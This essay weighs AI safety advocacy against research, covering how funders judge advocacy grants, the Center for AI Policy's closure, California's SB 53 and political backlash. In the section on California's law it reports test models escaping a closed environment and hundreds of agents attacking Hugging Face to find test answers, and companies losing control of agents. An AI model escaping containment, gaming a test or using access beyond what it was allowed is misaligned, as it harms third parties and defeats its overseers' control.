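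Evaluators can also ask each group when the policy would have happened without it. In a comment on Savoie's post, someone from Founders Pledge recalls that this worked better than asking organisations how much credit they deserved, which produced answers such as "40%" that were hard to interpret. An evaluator could then ask each group the same question about the others. If Encode said that ARI would have organised the state legislators' letter anyway, and ARI said the same about Encode, neither would have had much counterfactual impact on the letter, even if both had worked hard on it.

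Referees from the other side can help if they have specific knowledge. A former aide to Cruz, for instance, might remember which argument his office struggled to answer. The evaluator should interview several such people separately and give less weight to anyone who is raising money to fight safety groups.

Groups can make their claims more believable by publishing their failures. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* called the 2025 campaigns for state AI laws "high effort and low yield", even though SB 53 passed that year. This was easier for the Center to admit than it would have been for Encode, because the Center's Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53. A group's claims would be more believable still if it listed every bill it worked on, including those that failed, and said which of the successful ones would probably have passed without it.

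## How do funders judge advocacy grants?

Funders mostly judge an advocacy group before funding it, by weighing its plan, people and reputation. They publish little about what their grants achieved, and none of the main AI safety funders seems to have published a systematic review of its advocacy grants. A group that loses its funding may never learn whether it did poor work or the funder misjudged it.

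### What the funders have published

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gives the most explicit criteria. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance lists six: a plausible strategy for reducing catastrophic risk, track record, strategic judgement, awareness of what could go wrong, cost-effectiveness and scale. Staff weigh these "holistically", so an applicant cannot tell how much a weak track record would count against a good strategy. A first grant is typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and the funder considers renewing it once there is more evidence of success. The request's six subject areas do not include lobbying, although Open Philanthropy's earlier *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* listed "practice and influence" alongside research as work the funder supports.

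The same funder once tried to find out whether policy grants are generally worth their cost. Open Philanthropy's *Track record of policy-oriented philanthropy* describes a foundation that spent about $700 million on reducing tobacco use. If that work is credited with ten million fewer smokers, it cost $70 per person, which looks excellent. But if nine million of those people would have quit or never started anyway, it cost $700 each. Open Philanthropy had not vetted the figures, and concluded that finding a reasonably good answer could take an enormous, long-term effort.

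The other funders rely on individual judgement. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Colleagues may add their own scores, and the fund pays if the average clears a threshold, which was once between 2 and 2.5 and is now 2.9. The managers have no shared guide to what earns a 3. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a panel of recommenders, who send applicants anonymous comments. In one comment, a recommender said they had mainly deferred to people in Washington. Manifund gives budgets to individual regrantors and posts their reasons beside each grant. Its co-founder Austin Chen also co-wrote the estimates for AI safety YouTube channels, which at least compare results with costs.

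Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, says it attaches numerical predictions to the grants it recommends. In *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, an outside review for Giving What We Can, Townsend (2023) examined the private reasoning behind a selection of the fund's grants and endorsed the fund. This review is useful evidence about how carefully Longview chooses grants, but readers still cannot see how its predictions about advocacy turned out.

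The table adds what a former employee of one advocacy group found in 2025 by searching the funders' public grant lists for 501(c)(4) groups.

| Funder | Public account of how it chooses | Public grants to 501(c)(4) advocacy groups |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Six criteria without fixed weights | One group, Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | A panel process without common criteria | Several, including Encode |
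| Longview Philanthropy | A list of questions it asks | None, but it does not list most of its grants |
| Founders Pledge | A detailed description of its methods | None |
| Long-Term Future Fund | A scoring scale without a scoring guide | Apparently none |

### How Founders Pledge checks a charity's story

Founders Pledge has the most developed procedure for policy work. According to its *How we think about charity evaluation*, researchers forecast how likely a policy charity is to succeed, because a grant with a 1% chance of success is worth a thousand times as much as one with a 0.001% chance. For every charity they recommend, they also make forecasts that they can later score. When they have too little quantitative data, one researcher makes the case for the grant and others try to refute it.

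To assess a policy charity's past work, the researchers start with the charity's own account and look for independent referees and documents that confirm or contradict it. They rank referees by knowledge and motive. Among well-informed referees, they prefer someone with a reason to play down the charity's role, such as a person at a rival organisation, then an official with no reason to mislead, then a campaign partner, who may want to exaggerate. Anyone who knows less about the events ranks last.

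This ranking works better for praise than for criticism. Praise from a rival is strong evidence, but a rival who calls the charity's work useless may want its funding. Officials can also be biased, since they sometimes flatter the groups that lobby them. Sometimes no witness knows whether the advocacy worked. One health group pressed the World Health Organization to speed up its approval of a malaria vaccine, which the group expected no earlier than January. The approval came a few days before Christmas, and the group's director does not know whether the pressure helped.

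Founders Pledge does not fund 501(c)(4) work, so it has not applied the procedure to the groups that do most of the lobbying. Its *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* names four organisations: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, LawAI, the Effective Institutions Project and FAR AI. The case for the Effective Institutions Project still depends heavily on judgement. Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project AI governance* stresses the group's connections to a wide range of funders, which suggest that it could have influence but do not show that it has had any.

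### Judging advocates instead of campaigns

In their Stanford Social Innovation Review article, Teles and Schmitt argue that funders should mostly evaluate advocates rather than campaigns, because luck affects a single campaign too much for its result to reveal skill. Funders can judge an organisation's "strategic capacity", meaning its ability to read political changes, understand its opponents and switch tactics when old ones stop working. They should also ask whom policymakers and other advocates listen to. Teles and Schmitt compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who pieces together a picture from unreliable sources and knows which of them tend to lie.

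Teles and Schmitt recommend that funders spread their money over many organisations and strategies, accept a lot of failures, and judge the whole collection of grants over the longest feasible period. They cite conservative foundations whose staff spent much of their time reading what their grantees wrote instead of asking for statistics.

The argument about noise is right, but the same noise makes skill hard to verify. Suppose one group wins 30% of its campaigns in the long run and another wins 20%. After ten campaigns each, the better group will have more wins only about 60% of the time. The two will tie 18% of the time, and the worse group will be ahead 22% of the time. Ten federal campaigns could easily take a decade, so a funder who trusts an evaluator's sense of who is skilled will wait a long time to find out whether the evaluator was right. In the meantime, the evaluator's "trained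 judgement" could just be a preference for people they like.

The director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group that several of these funders turned down, wants funders to use much more formal methods. Before joining CAIP, the director spent five years helping to run competitions for homelessness grants in about 30 US counties, where applicants knew in advance how many points they could earn for each result. For example, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged. Funders could overrule the total if they explained why.

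Teles and Schmitt object to borrowing methods from service programmes because influence is much harder to count than, for example, the apartments a housing programme provides. But a scoring guide would be useful even if it measured impact badly, because applicants would know what the funder wanted and the funder could notice if it was holding advocates to a stricter standard than researchers. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* proposes a compromise in which funders rate a planned campaign on nine conditions, such as good timing and effective champions, and use the ratings to support expert judgement.

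In Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, an interview about his article with Schmitt, Teles still wants organisations to measure whatever helps them improve, but he worries that measurement turns into an audit once donors start looking at the numbers.

### Checking afterwards

Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, argues in *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* that donors put their effort into predicting what a grant will do and rarely check the results. He cites a survey by the think tank Future Matters in which 13 of 22 major donors could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. Those 13 included four of the six donors who worked at frontier developers.

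Grantees tend to report whatever sounds best unless funders ask specific questions. One told a client of Lewars's that it had made 20 policy recommendations, but admitted when pressed that governments had at least partially implemented only 20% of them. In a comment on the same essay, Lewars recalls an organisation that counted it as a success when someone it had placed in government wrote a memo on AI safety for the National Security Council, even though the administration had already done the opposite of what the memo recommended.

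His remedy is to agree on a handful of outcomes before sending the money, have the grantee put a probability on each, and score them once a year. A climate group that did this in 2025 gave itself a 25% chance of protecting one federal loan subsidy and a 60% chance of keeping tax credits for geothermal and nuclear power. A donor can then see whether a group is overconfident or is choosing only easy targets. Lewars estimates that the scoring takes a grantee about half a day. (He also sells this kind of help, and recommends that donors who give more than $1 million a year pay for it.)

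The method tests whether a group can predict events, not whether it changes them. If the tax credits survive, the climate group's 60% forecast was reasonable, but the credits might have survived without any lobbying. Someone other than the grantee should forecast what would happen without the group, because the grantee has a reason to make that number low.

### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

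CAIP lobbied Congress for strong laws against catastrophic risk, including licences for the most powerful models. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. In about two years, its staff had held 406 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings that reached more than 150 of them. Three offices accepted its edits to draft bills. Those edits gave a safety office more powers, made safety officials financially independent and assigned new authority to agencies that could use it. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices cited it in press releases.

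A former employee concluded that nobody really knows whether CAIP had an impact. The edits are the best evidence, since an office must have chosen to accept them, but an edit to a draft bill reduces risk only if the bill passes and agencies carry it out. The employee also argued that CAIP was building relationships that would have produced results later. That is plausible for a two-year-old group, but nobody can check it now that CAIP has closed.

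One explanation for the closure is that CAIP made serious mistakes. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about direction, and two founding members left early. The former employee had expected to blame the funders, but gave these problems more weight after talking to people who knew how the funders think.

The other explanation is that funders set the bar too high for advocacy. Open Philanthropy told CAIP that the group's counterfactual impact did not clear an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups. It doubted CAIP's political skills and found the group's lobbying record better than expected but still not strong enough. Longview called CAIP's work good but had more promising options than its donors could pay for. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection. None of them gave CAIP a score or named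 a target it had missed, and CAIP's director later asked how many bills Open Philanthropy would have expected the group to edit for $2 million.

Both explanations are probably partly right. CAIP's mistakes help explain why donors preferred other advocacy groups, such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. They do not explain why CAIP, which two funders praised, could find nobody to keep it open. That depended on how much money funders were willing to put into advocacy as a whole.

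### Bias or caution?

CAIP's former staff suspect that funders' backgrounds make them favour research. By the director's count, based largely on LinkedIn profiles, the five largest institutional funders employ four people with academic-style research backgrounds for every expert in advocacy. The count shows who makes the decisions, but not whether their backgrounds affect what they decide. The Long-Term Future Fund could test this with its own records, because several managers sometimes score the same application. If managers with political experience consistently scored advocacy higher than their colleagues did, that would show that background matters, though not whose scores were better.

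The former employee also complains that funders prefer groups with immediate, concrete outputs. This doesn't fit CAIP's case well, because CAIP had plenty of outputs and Open Philanthropy doubted its political skill, which is much closer to what Teles and Schmitt want funders to judge. The director made nearly the opposite complaint, that funders used too few numbers.

The law restricts philanthropic funding of lobbying and attempts to influence elections, as Open Philanthropy noted when it began to study policy work. Foundations, donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money already set aside for charity) and company matching schemes often cannot give to 501(c)(4)s. The former employee estimates that this makes about 38% of US giving unavailable to them. A funder that turns down a good lobbying group may therefore be saving scarce unrestricted money for a better one. But the limits affect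 all such groups equally, so they cannot explain why CAIP in particular closed.

Funders also have reasons besides tax to be cautious. Clumsy advocacy could make AI safety a partisan issue or help pass a bad law, and a weak group might use up the little time congressional staff have for the subject. The former employee doubts that groups on the same side compete much for attention, and points out that Representative Bill Foster went to other AI safety events after attending one of CAIP's. But one congressman who was already interested is weak evidence, since a junior staff member who sits through a bad meeting may not agree to another.

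### New money in 2026

Coefficient Giving closed its open call for AI governance proposals in January 2026. It expects to keep increasing its giving in this area, but wants its staff to spend more time looking for important gaps themselves. Advocacy could benefit if staff decide it is one of those gaps, but groups they don't already know could find it harder to get funding without an open call. Coefficient Giving's total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, with over $200 million coming from donors other than Good Ventures, its original partner. These figures cover all its causes and don't show how much went to AI advocacy.

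Employees of AI companies may change the field more. InvestmentNews' *Wealthy donors stay the course on giving as Anthropic funnels AI fortunes* (February 2026) linked Anthropic to new philanthropic money, and some of the company's employees gave to safety super PACs that year. Individuals can give to 501(c)(4)s and super PACs without a foundation's legal concerns, unless they have already put the money into a donor-advised fund. Lewars expects many of these donors to have little or no grantmaking experience. If they rely on existing funders for advice, the same few people will influence where much more money goes. If they choose for themselves, a group like CAIP will have more chances to find a backer, but so will groups that existing funders rejected for good reasons.

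## Have the laws reduced risk, and has advocacy had costs?

There is little sign so far that the new laws have made frontier AI safer, but they are recent. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026. Advocacy has probably had downsides too, but they are at least as hard to trace to advocates as the benefits.

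### The first test of California's law

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 AI agents attacked it over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

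Safety advocates had pressed for incident reporting with this kind of event in mind, but SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. State officials said it fell below the law's threshold (Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts losing control of a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins days later (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

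The vetoed SB 1047 had a wider definition, which covered a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. Scott Wiener thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the bill.

California did sue OpenAI in November, but under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it has published detailed reports on the incident (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

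The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but told the public about only 27. If so, voluntary disclosure revealed about a third of the incidents at most. This strengthens the case for mandatory reporting, but also suggests that SB 53's reporting requirement is too narrow.

### What companies did differently

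The table separates what companies or governments could already do from what the state laws added.

| Conduct | Without the new laws | Added by the new laws |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Several companies published them from 2023 | A duty to publish them, follow them and explain major changes |
| Incident reports | Companies disclosed the 2026 break-ins themselves | Confidential reports to California, in unknown numbers |
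| Whistleblowing | Protection mainly for reporting illegal acts | Protection for some safety staff who report serious dangers |
| Enforcement | California's suit against OpenAI | Fines of up to $1 million in California |
| Delays | OpenAI paused some work on a new model | None that a state law clearly required |

In August, OpenAI said its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for hacking ability. It paused some internal work on Astra until it had better security (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so it may have given OpenAI's safety staff another argument for pausing. But the threat of a $1 million fine can hardly explain the decision, since OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

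OpenAI also began rewriting its safety framework because of the break-ins, not because of the law. But the law requires OpenAI to publish any major change within 30 days and give its reasons. Before 2026, a company could weaken its framework without explaining why.

Outsiders cannot see much of the other new conduct. Large developers must send California summaries of how they assess the risks of models they use internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, as are incident reports and whistleblowers' reports. California's first annual overviews of incidents and whistleblowing are not due until 2027, so nobody outside government can yet count the cases. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments left too few people eligible for whistleblower protection. A low count of whistleblower reports in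 2027 could mean that few employees saw anything dangerous, or that those who did were not eligible for protection.

The effect of the EU rules is even harder to isolate. The rules and SB 53 both require safety frameworks from many of the same companies, and most of those companies had frameworks before either law applied.

### Transparency without the power to stop a release

Some safety advocates think transparency laws do little on their own, because a company can report that its model looks dangerous and then release it. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In June 2026, the federal government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

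Defenders of transparency reply that a company forced to publish bad test results has a strong reason to fix the problems they reveal. They also expect disclosure to help legislators write better laws later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, co-led the working group behind this approach, so the report's support for it is unsurprising. The report also says that California needs to make sure companies disclose enough about serious incidents.

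Events in 2026 only partly support the idea that SB 53 would produce the evidence for stronger rules. The break-ins persuaded many officials that they needed to do more, but the public learned about the break-ins from voluntary disclosures and a state investigation. Confidential reports may also have influenced officials.

### Do mild laws prevent stronger ones?

California offers evidence that a mild law can prevent a stronger one, but can also give politicians something to build on. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, describes SB 53 as a compromise that dropped safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. Governor Hochul then used it as the model for weakening New York's bill.

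But California reopened the subject within a year. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that his September order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. He also signed one law on independent organisations that check AI systems and another that creates a register of AI auditors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations that go much further:

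- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
- Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to report more incidents.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- It could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

The last two go beyond anything in SB 1047. California's politicians are still considering these proposals, so SB 53 has not satisfied them for good. It may still have delayed a stronger law by a year or two, if legislators would otherwise have passed one in 2025. That seems unlikely, given that Newsom had just vetoed a stronger bill.

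The break-ins probably did more than SB 53 to bring about these proposals, though officials already had a law to amend. The proposals are not yet law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an expert who thinks the request could help OpenAI keep its lead, since smaller rivals would find compliance harder to afford. A safety law that leaves two or three companies in control of the technology would still reduce some risks, but many advocates would think the harm outweighed the benefit.

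### Did working with Biden make the issue partisan?

Some advocates blame their own side for Republican opposition to AI regulation. They say that safety groups took their proposals to the people in power, who happened to be Democrats, and that Republicans turned against a fairly neutral subject once Biden adopted some of the proposals in an executive order. The order needed no votes in Congress, so nobody had to recruit Republicans who might have defended it later. Trump revoked it after less than 15 months. On this view, advocates gave up a chance of lasting support in exchange for testing rules that could not have stopped a dangerous release.

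Others answer that Republicans only weakly opposed whatever Biden supported. One advocate who met Republican congressional staff in 2025 found them open to reducing catastrophic risks and mostly waiting to hear the new administration's position.

Later events fit this reply better. Republicans did much to defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, and Trump signed his own order on early access to models in June 2026. That August, Iowa's Republican attorney general, Brenna Bird, led 15 states in demanding transparency from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). The Biden order may still have delayed federal action in 2025, but Republican opposition doesn't look permanent. Advocates also don't deserve all the blame for it, since many Republicans dislike regulation of any industry.

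Advocates can reduce this risk with little effort by asking for sponsors from both parties before they endorse a bill, although some bills will have to wait as a result.

### Did state bills provoke the super PACs?

Leading the Future launched two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act and a month after the Senate dropped the moratorium. The timing and the choice of Alex Bores as its first target suggest that state bills provoked it.

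But its founders were copying Fairshake, and they might have built a similar network even if the only state bills had been about deepfakes and hiring. My best guess is that the frontier bills affected whom it attacked more than whether it existed.

The network also provoked a response. Curi reports that one safety donor, Jacob Eliosoff, decided to give after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising and support for candidates. OpenAI's president withdrew his planned second gift to the network partly because the company's staff revolted. Since the safety side outspent the network, the provocation may have hurt the industry as much as safety advocates. It still diverted safety money that could have paid for other work.

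### The attacks of September 2026

In September 2026, after the break-ins, several AI executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, called for slower development. President Trump called fears of AI a hoax, and his officials then attacked effective altruism, whose donors have funded much AI safety work. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) also describes the administration casting effective altruists as the enemy.

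The following week, a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House. It claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, helped build the movement's network. Amodei denies being a member (Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*).

This is the clearest evidence of a backlash, but much of it would probably have happened without the advocates. The administration worried that regulation would help China and hurt a stock market that depended on AI companies. It had already fallen out with Anthropic that year, and Trump's allies disliked Amodei's politics. The attacks were a direct response to warnings from the heads of AI companies, who were reacting to real incidents. Advocates may have influenced those executives over the years, but no petition or protest set off the attacks.

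The advocates' funding history probably affected how Trump's allies attacked them. A few donors connected to one movement had funded many of the groups, which made it easy to portray concern about AI as the project of a strange sect. If the money had come from a wider range of donors, Trump's allies would have had to criticize the groups in a different way.

The attacks also bear on an old argument about whether alarming campaigns hurt or help more moderate ones. Critics fear that talk of extinction makes quieter safety groups look like cranks, and the memo did treat a varied movement as a single network. Defenders reply that radical demands make modest ones look reasonable. The British government first rejected a shutdown power and later proposed inspections, which fits the defenders' view, but the break-ins could explain the change just as well.

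It isn't clear that the attacks worked. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and reports that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began. Trump had dinner with Amodei three days after the memo became public (Constantin, 2026, *Let's go and let's win*). By early October, companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump himself had set out, according to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball). The attacks may do more harm later, if Republican legislators who were willing to support safety rules now worry about looking like allies of effective altruism.

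### How a chance of harm changes the estimate

Suppose a campaign has a 60% chance of doing good worth 1 and a 40% chance of doing harm worth 1. Its expected value is

(0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 1) = 0.2

If the chance of doing good is really 50%, the campaign's average effect is zero, and at 45% it is harmful. In politics, few people could reliably tell a 60% chance from a 45% one. The size of the harm matters just as much, as the next table shows.

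| Chance of doing good | Harm worth 0.5 | Harm worth 1 | Harm worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 40% | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

Most real campaigns change nothing, which brings their expected value closer to zero without changing its sign. If doing good counts as 1 and doing equal harm as −1, a campaign with a 6% chance of good, a 4% chance of harm and a 90% chance of no effect has an expected value of 0.02.

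An estimate of a campaign's value should subtract only the harm that the campaign causes. For example, a campaign might raise the chance of a good law worth 1 unit by 20 percentage points, while a backlash that does 1 unit of harm has a 40% chance of happening. Subtracting the whole backlash gives −0.2, so the campaign looks harmful. But if the backlash had a 30% chance of happening anyway, the campaign added only 10 points to it and is worth 0.1. Blaming advocates for all of the September attacks likewise ignores the chance that attacks would have happened without them.

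The risk of a harmful campaign can also grow when several groups decide separately. If a campaign would do more harm than good, and each of five groups has an independent 20% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Groups can lower this chance by consulting each other before they try anything that could damage the whole movement, but requiring everyone to agree would also block good campaigns.

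A donor who is unsure whether a campaign will do good or harm can sometimes run a small trial first. Suppose the campaign will produce either a benefit of 1 or a harm of 1, and its chance of doing good is equally likely to be 70% or 40%. Funding it without a trial has an expected value of 0.1. If a trial could show which chance was correct, the donor would fund the campaign only if it was 70%, and the expected value would double to 0.2, minus the cost of the trial. A trial in one state might reveal whether legislators resent a message, but it would be unlikely to reveal a backlash that takes years to develop.

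## Does an extra dollar do more good in advocacy or in research?

For an individual donor whose money can go anywhere, an extra dollar probably does more good in advocacy than in research, mainly because advocacy has received so little money. But nobody has measured what an extra dollar achieves in either field, and most of the answer from the usual calculation comes from its assumptions.

People who argue about this often mean different kinds of research. Some compare advocacy with policy research, which works out what laws and institutions should govern AI, while others compare it with technical research, which tries to make AI systems safer. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, thinks AI governance has too many researchers and too few advocates, but he told a reader in 2025 that he had no complaints about technical research.

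*Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 appeal to donors, uses 501(c)(3) as shorthand for research and 501(c)(4) for advocacy. But a reader pointed out that some 501(c)(3)s, such as PauseAI US, mainly do advocacy and are also short of money. Tax-deductible gifts can therefore pay for advocacy, though not for much lobbying.

### Where the ratios come from

Green-Lowe counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in US AI governance, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He did this in a few hours in 2025, using websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorting people mostly by job title. He did not publish the list, so outsiders cannot check how he classified anyone. The table shows how the ratio changes under other reasonable ways of counting.

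| Counting rule | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Adding his own ten staff, all as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Crediting researchers' part-time advocacy | 180 | 65 | 2.8 |
| Adding 64 researchers at three British groups | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |

Job titles can also hide who influences policy. LawAI's researchers wrote the analysis that reached Senate leaders during the moratorium fight, but a count by title would probably classify their work as research rather than advocacy.

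Green-Lowe argues that support work is only as valuable as the team it supports. Two people building houses on a large plot don't need a full-time surveyor, but a thousand do. If policy research helps only by making advocates more effective, 200 researchers are too many for fewer than 60 advocates. But the right ratio depends on the task. A space mission needs far more engineers than astronauts, and one good legal analysis can serve every advocate.

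The claim that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy comes from a former colleague of Green-Lowe's, who looked through funders' public grant lists without adding everything up. The lists suggested less than 2%, and someone familiar with the field guessed 2.5%. If total AI safety spending is $800 million a year, which is also a guess, 2.5% would be $20 million for direct advocacy. The colleague put the share between 1% and 15% and the total between $400 million and $2 billion, so the amount could be anywhere from $4 million to $300 million.

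The 3% figure also predates the 2026 elections, on which safety groups and individual donors spent about $48 million. Adding that to the $20 million, with research spending unchanged, raises advocacy's share to about 8%.

The summary of Michael Dickens's *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps* gives a similar figure, putting funding for getting safety measures adopted at less than 10% of research funding. But the think tank Rethink Priorities wrote the summary, and Dickens admits in the main text to not having seriously tried to estimate the amounts.

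*Stop donating to AI safety research* found only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient Giving's AI fund listed for 2025. A reader then named five more of over $1 million each, including grants to the research institute GovAI and the Center for a New American Security. The writer had searched the list for the word "policy" and conceded that this was not a robust method. As far as the writer knew, none of the eight grants could pay for much lobbying, so the correction weakens the claim about policy work but not the claim about lobbying groups. The only grant to a lobbying group that the writer found was $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024. MATS, a fellowship that trains safety researchers, received nearly $40 million from the same funder in 2025.

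### The case for advocacy

Without a legal duty, a company can ignore safety research that would slow it down. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that safety research could even raise P(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, because reckless companies will pull ahead if only cautious ones adopt each new safety method.

The writer admits that the weakest premise may be that safety work slows a company down. Customers and investors may prefer safer companies, and careless companies may lose time to their own accidents. OpenAI's costly delays in 2026 support the premise, but they also show that companies sometimes accept such costs when the law doesn't clearly require them to.

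*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026) makes the broadest case for advocacy. Segerie declares an interest as the head of CeSIA, a French think tank that talks to policymakers about AI risk. The essay argues that companies are not using existing safety measures, and that governments will not make them use these until more officials understand the danger. In a rating by the non-profit SaferAI, the best company scored 35%, while a company that combined every good practice already used in the industry would score 59%. Companies could therefore improve a lot without new research, though the rating measures their practices, not the remaining risk.

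Segerie also cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of the chance that AI systems seize control from humans. Greenblatt put it at about 45% if the world continues with roughly its current effort, and 7% under a strong international agreement that slows development. He has since raised the 7% to about 19%, which lowers the estimated reduction in risk from the agreement from 84% to 58%.

Even the corrected figures estimate the value of a political success rather than a donation. If a $100 million campaign raised the chance of such an agreement by one percentage point, it would reduce the risk by 0.26 percentage points. Part of the agreement's benefit would come from giving companies time to apply technical research, so its value also depends on having good research to apply.

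Some of Segerie's other numbers need similar care. The essay's abstract applies the ratio of 3.6 researchers per advocate to all of US AI safety, although Green-Lowe left out technical researchers. The essay also reports that only one of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI contained the word "takeover". A reader who checked the submissions with an AI model found that 108 (7%) raised concerns about loss of control. Segerie replied that only about nine discussed extinction or a permanent loss of human power.

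Segerie wants at least as many advocates as researchers in US AI governance, and perhaps three times as many. By Green-Lowe's count, reaching equal numbers would mean moving about 73 people from research to advocacy, and reaching three advocates per researcher would mean moving about 138.

The evidence on persuasion is less encouraging. Segerie cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that policymakers need to hear the same message many times from different people. That may be true, but the repetition raises the cost of persuading each policymaker.

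### The case for research

Companies have good reasons to adopt safety techniques that are cheap enough, because accidents drive away customers and bring lawsuits. Green-Lowe agrees that industry will take up most good technical ideas soon after researchers invent them. A donor might therefore prefer to make safety cheaper rather than try to defeat a very rich industry in politics.

Companies can still be slow to adopt published safety methods. Researchers at Anthropic published a method called constitutional classifiers, which filters out dangerous requests and answers. More than a year later, according to Segerie, there was no ready-made version that other companies could install. Paying engineers to build one might do more good than funding another research paper or another lobbyist.

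Advocates also need evidence and sound proposals. Segerie uses the same technical study in every presentation to policymakers, because it shows AI models in simulated tests acting against the people they work for. Research can also win over eminent scientists, whose support can influence officials. Green-Lowe replies that the first such scientist can transform a campaign, but the tenth adds little.

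Another argument for research is that industry can outspend any campaign. Seven technology companies already spend about 40 times as much on federal lobbying as safety groups do, and they could respond to a larger campaign by spending more. Green-Lowe points out that these companies would employ most of their lobbyists anyway, to work on copyright, electricity and privacy, and would notice any serious safety bill. Matching a campaign would also cost them money, so their response lowers the value of each advocacy dollar, but probably not to zero.

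Capable advocates may be scarcer than money. Green-Lowe's former colleague reports that most AI safety advocates have at least ten years' experience, and that more than ten programmes train people for AI safety research but none trains them directly for advocacy. One of the Center for AI Policy's problems was hiring too quickly. But a lobbyist in Britain with five or six years' experience commented on *Stop donating to AI safety research* that only one or two suitable jobs had come up in the previous six to twelve months.

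Some of this shortage may come from a lack of long-term funding. Experienced lobbyists with mortgages are reluctant to join a group that could close in six months, so Green-Lowe asks donors to commit money for several years. If he is right, a promise of three years' funding could attract people that the same amount, given one year at a time, would not.

### Would companies have paid for the research anyway?

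An essay from September 2026 argues that donors get little from funding technical research that is already in companies' commercial interest. Some safety work benefits a company by protecting its brand and helping it avoid lawsuits and regulation. The company will pay for such work until another dollar spent on safety earns no more than another dollar spent on making its models more capable. If a donor pays for similar work, the company can spend less on it.

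Suppose a $1 million gift for safety research leads companies to cut their own spending on similar research by $800,000. Then only $200,000 of research is new, and the companies may use what they save to make their models more capable. The loss should be greatest for commercially valuable work, such as training today's models to refuse harmful requests, and smallest for work with little commercial value, such as ways to verify a treaty or long-shot methods for controlling much more capable systems.

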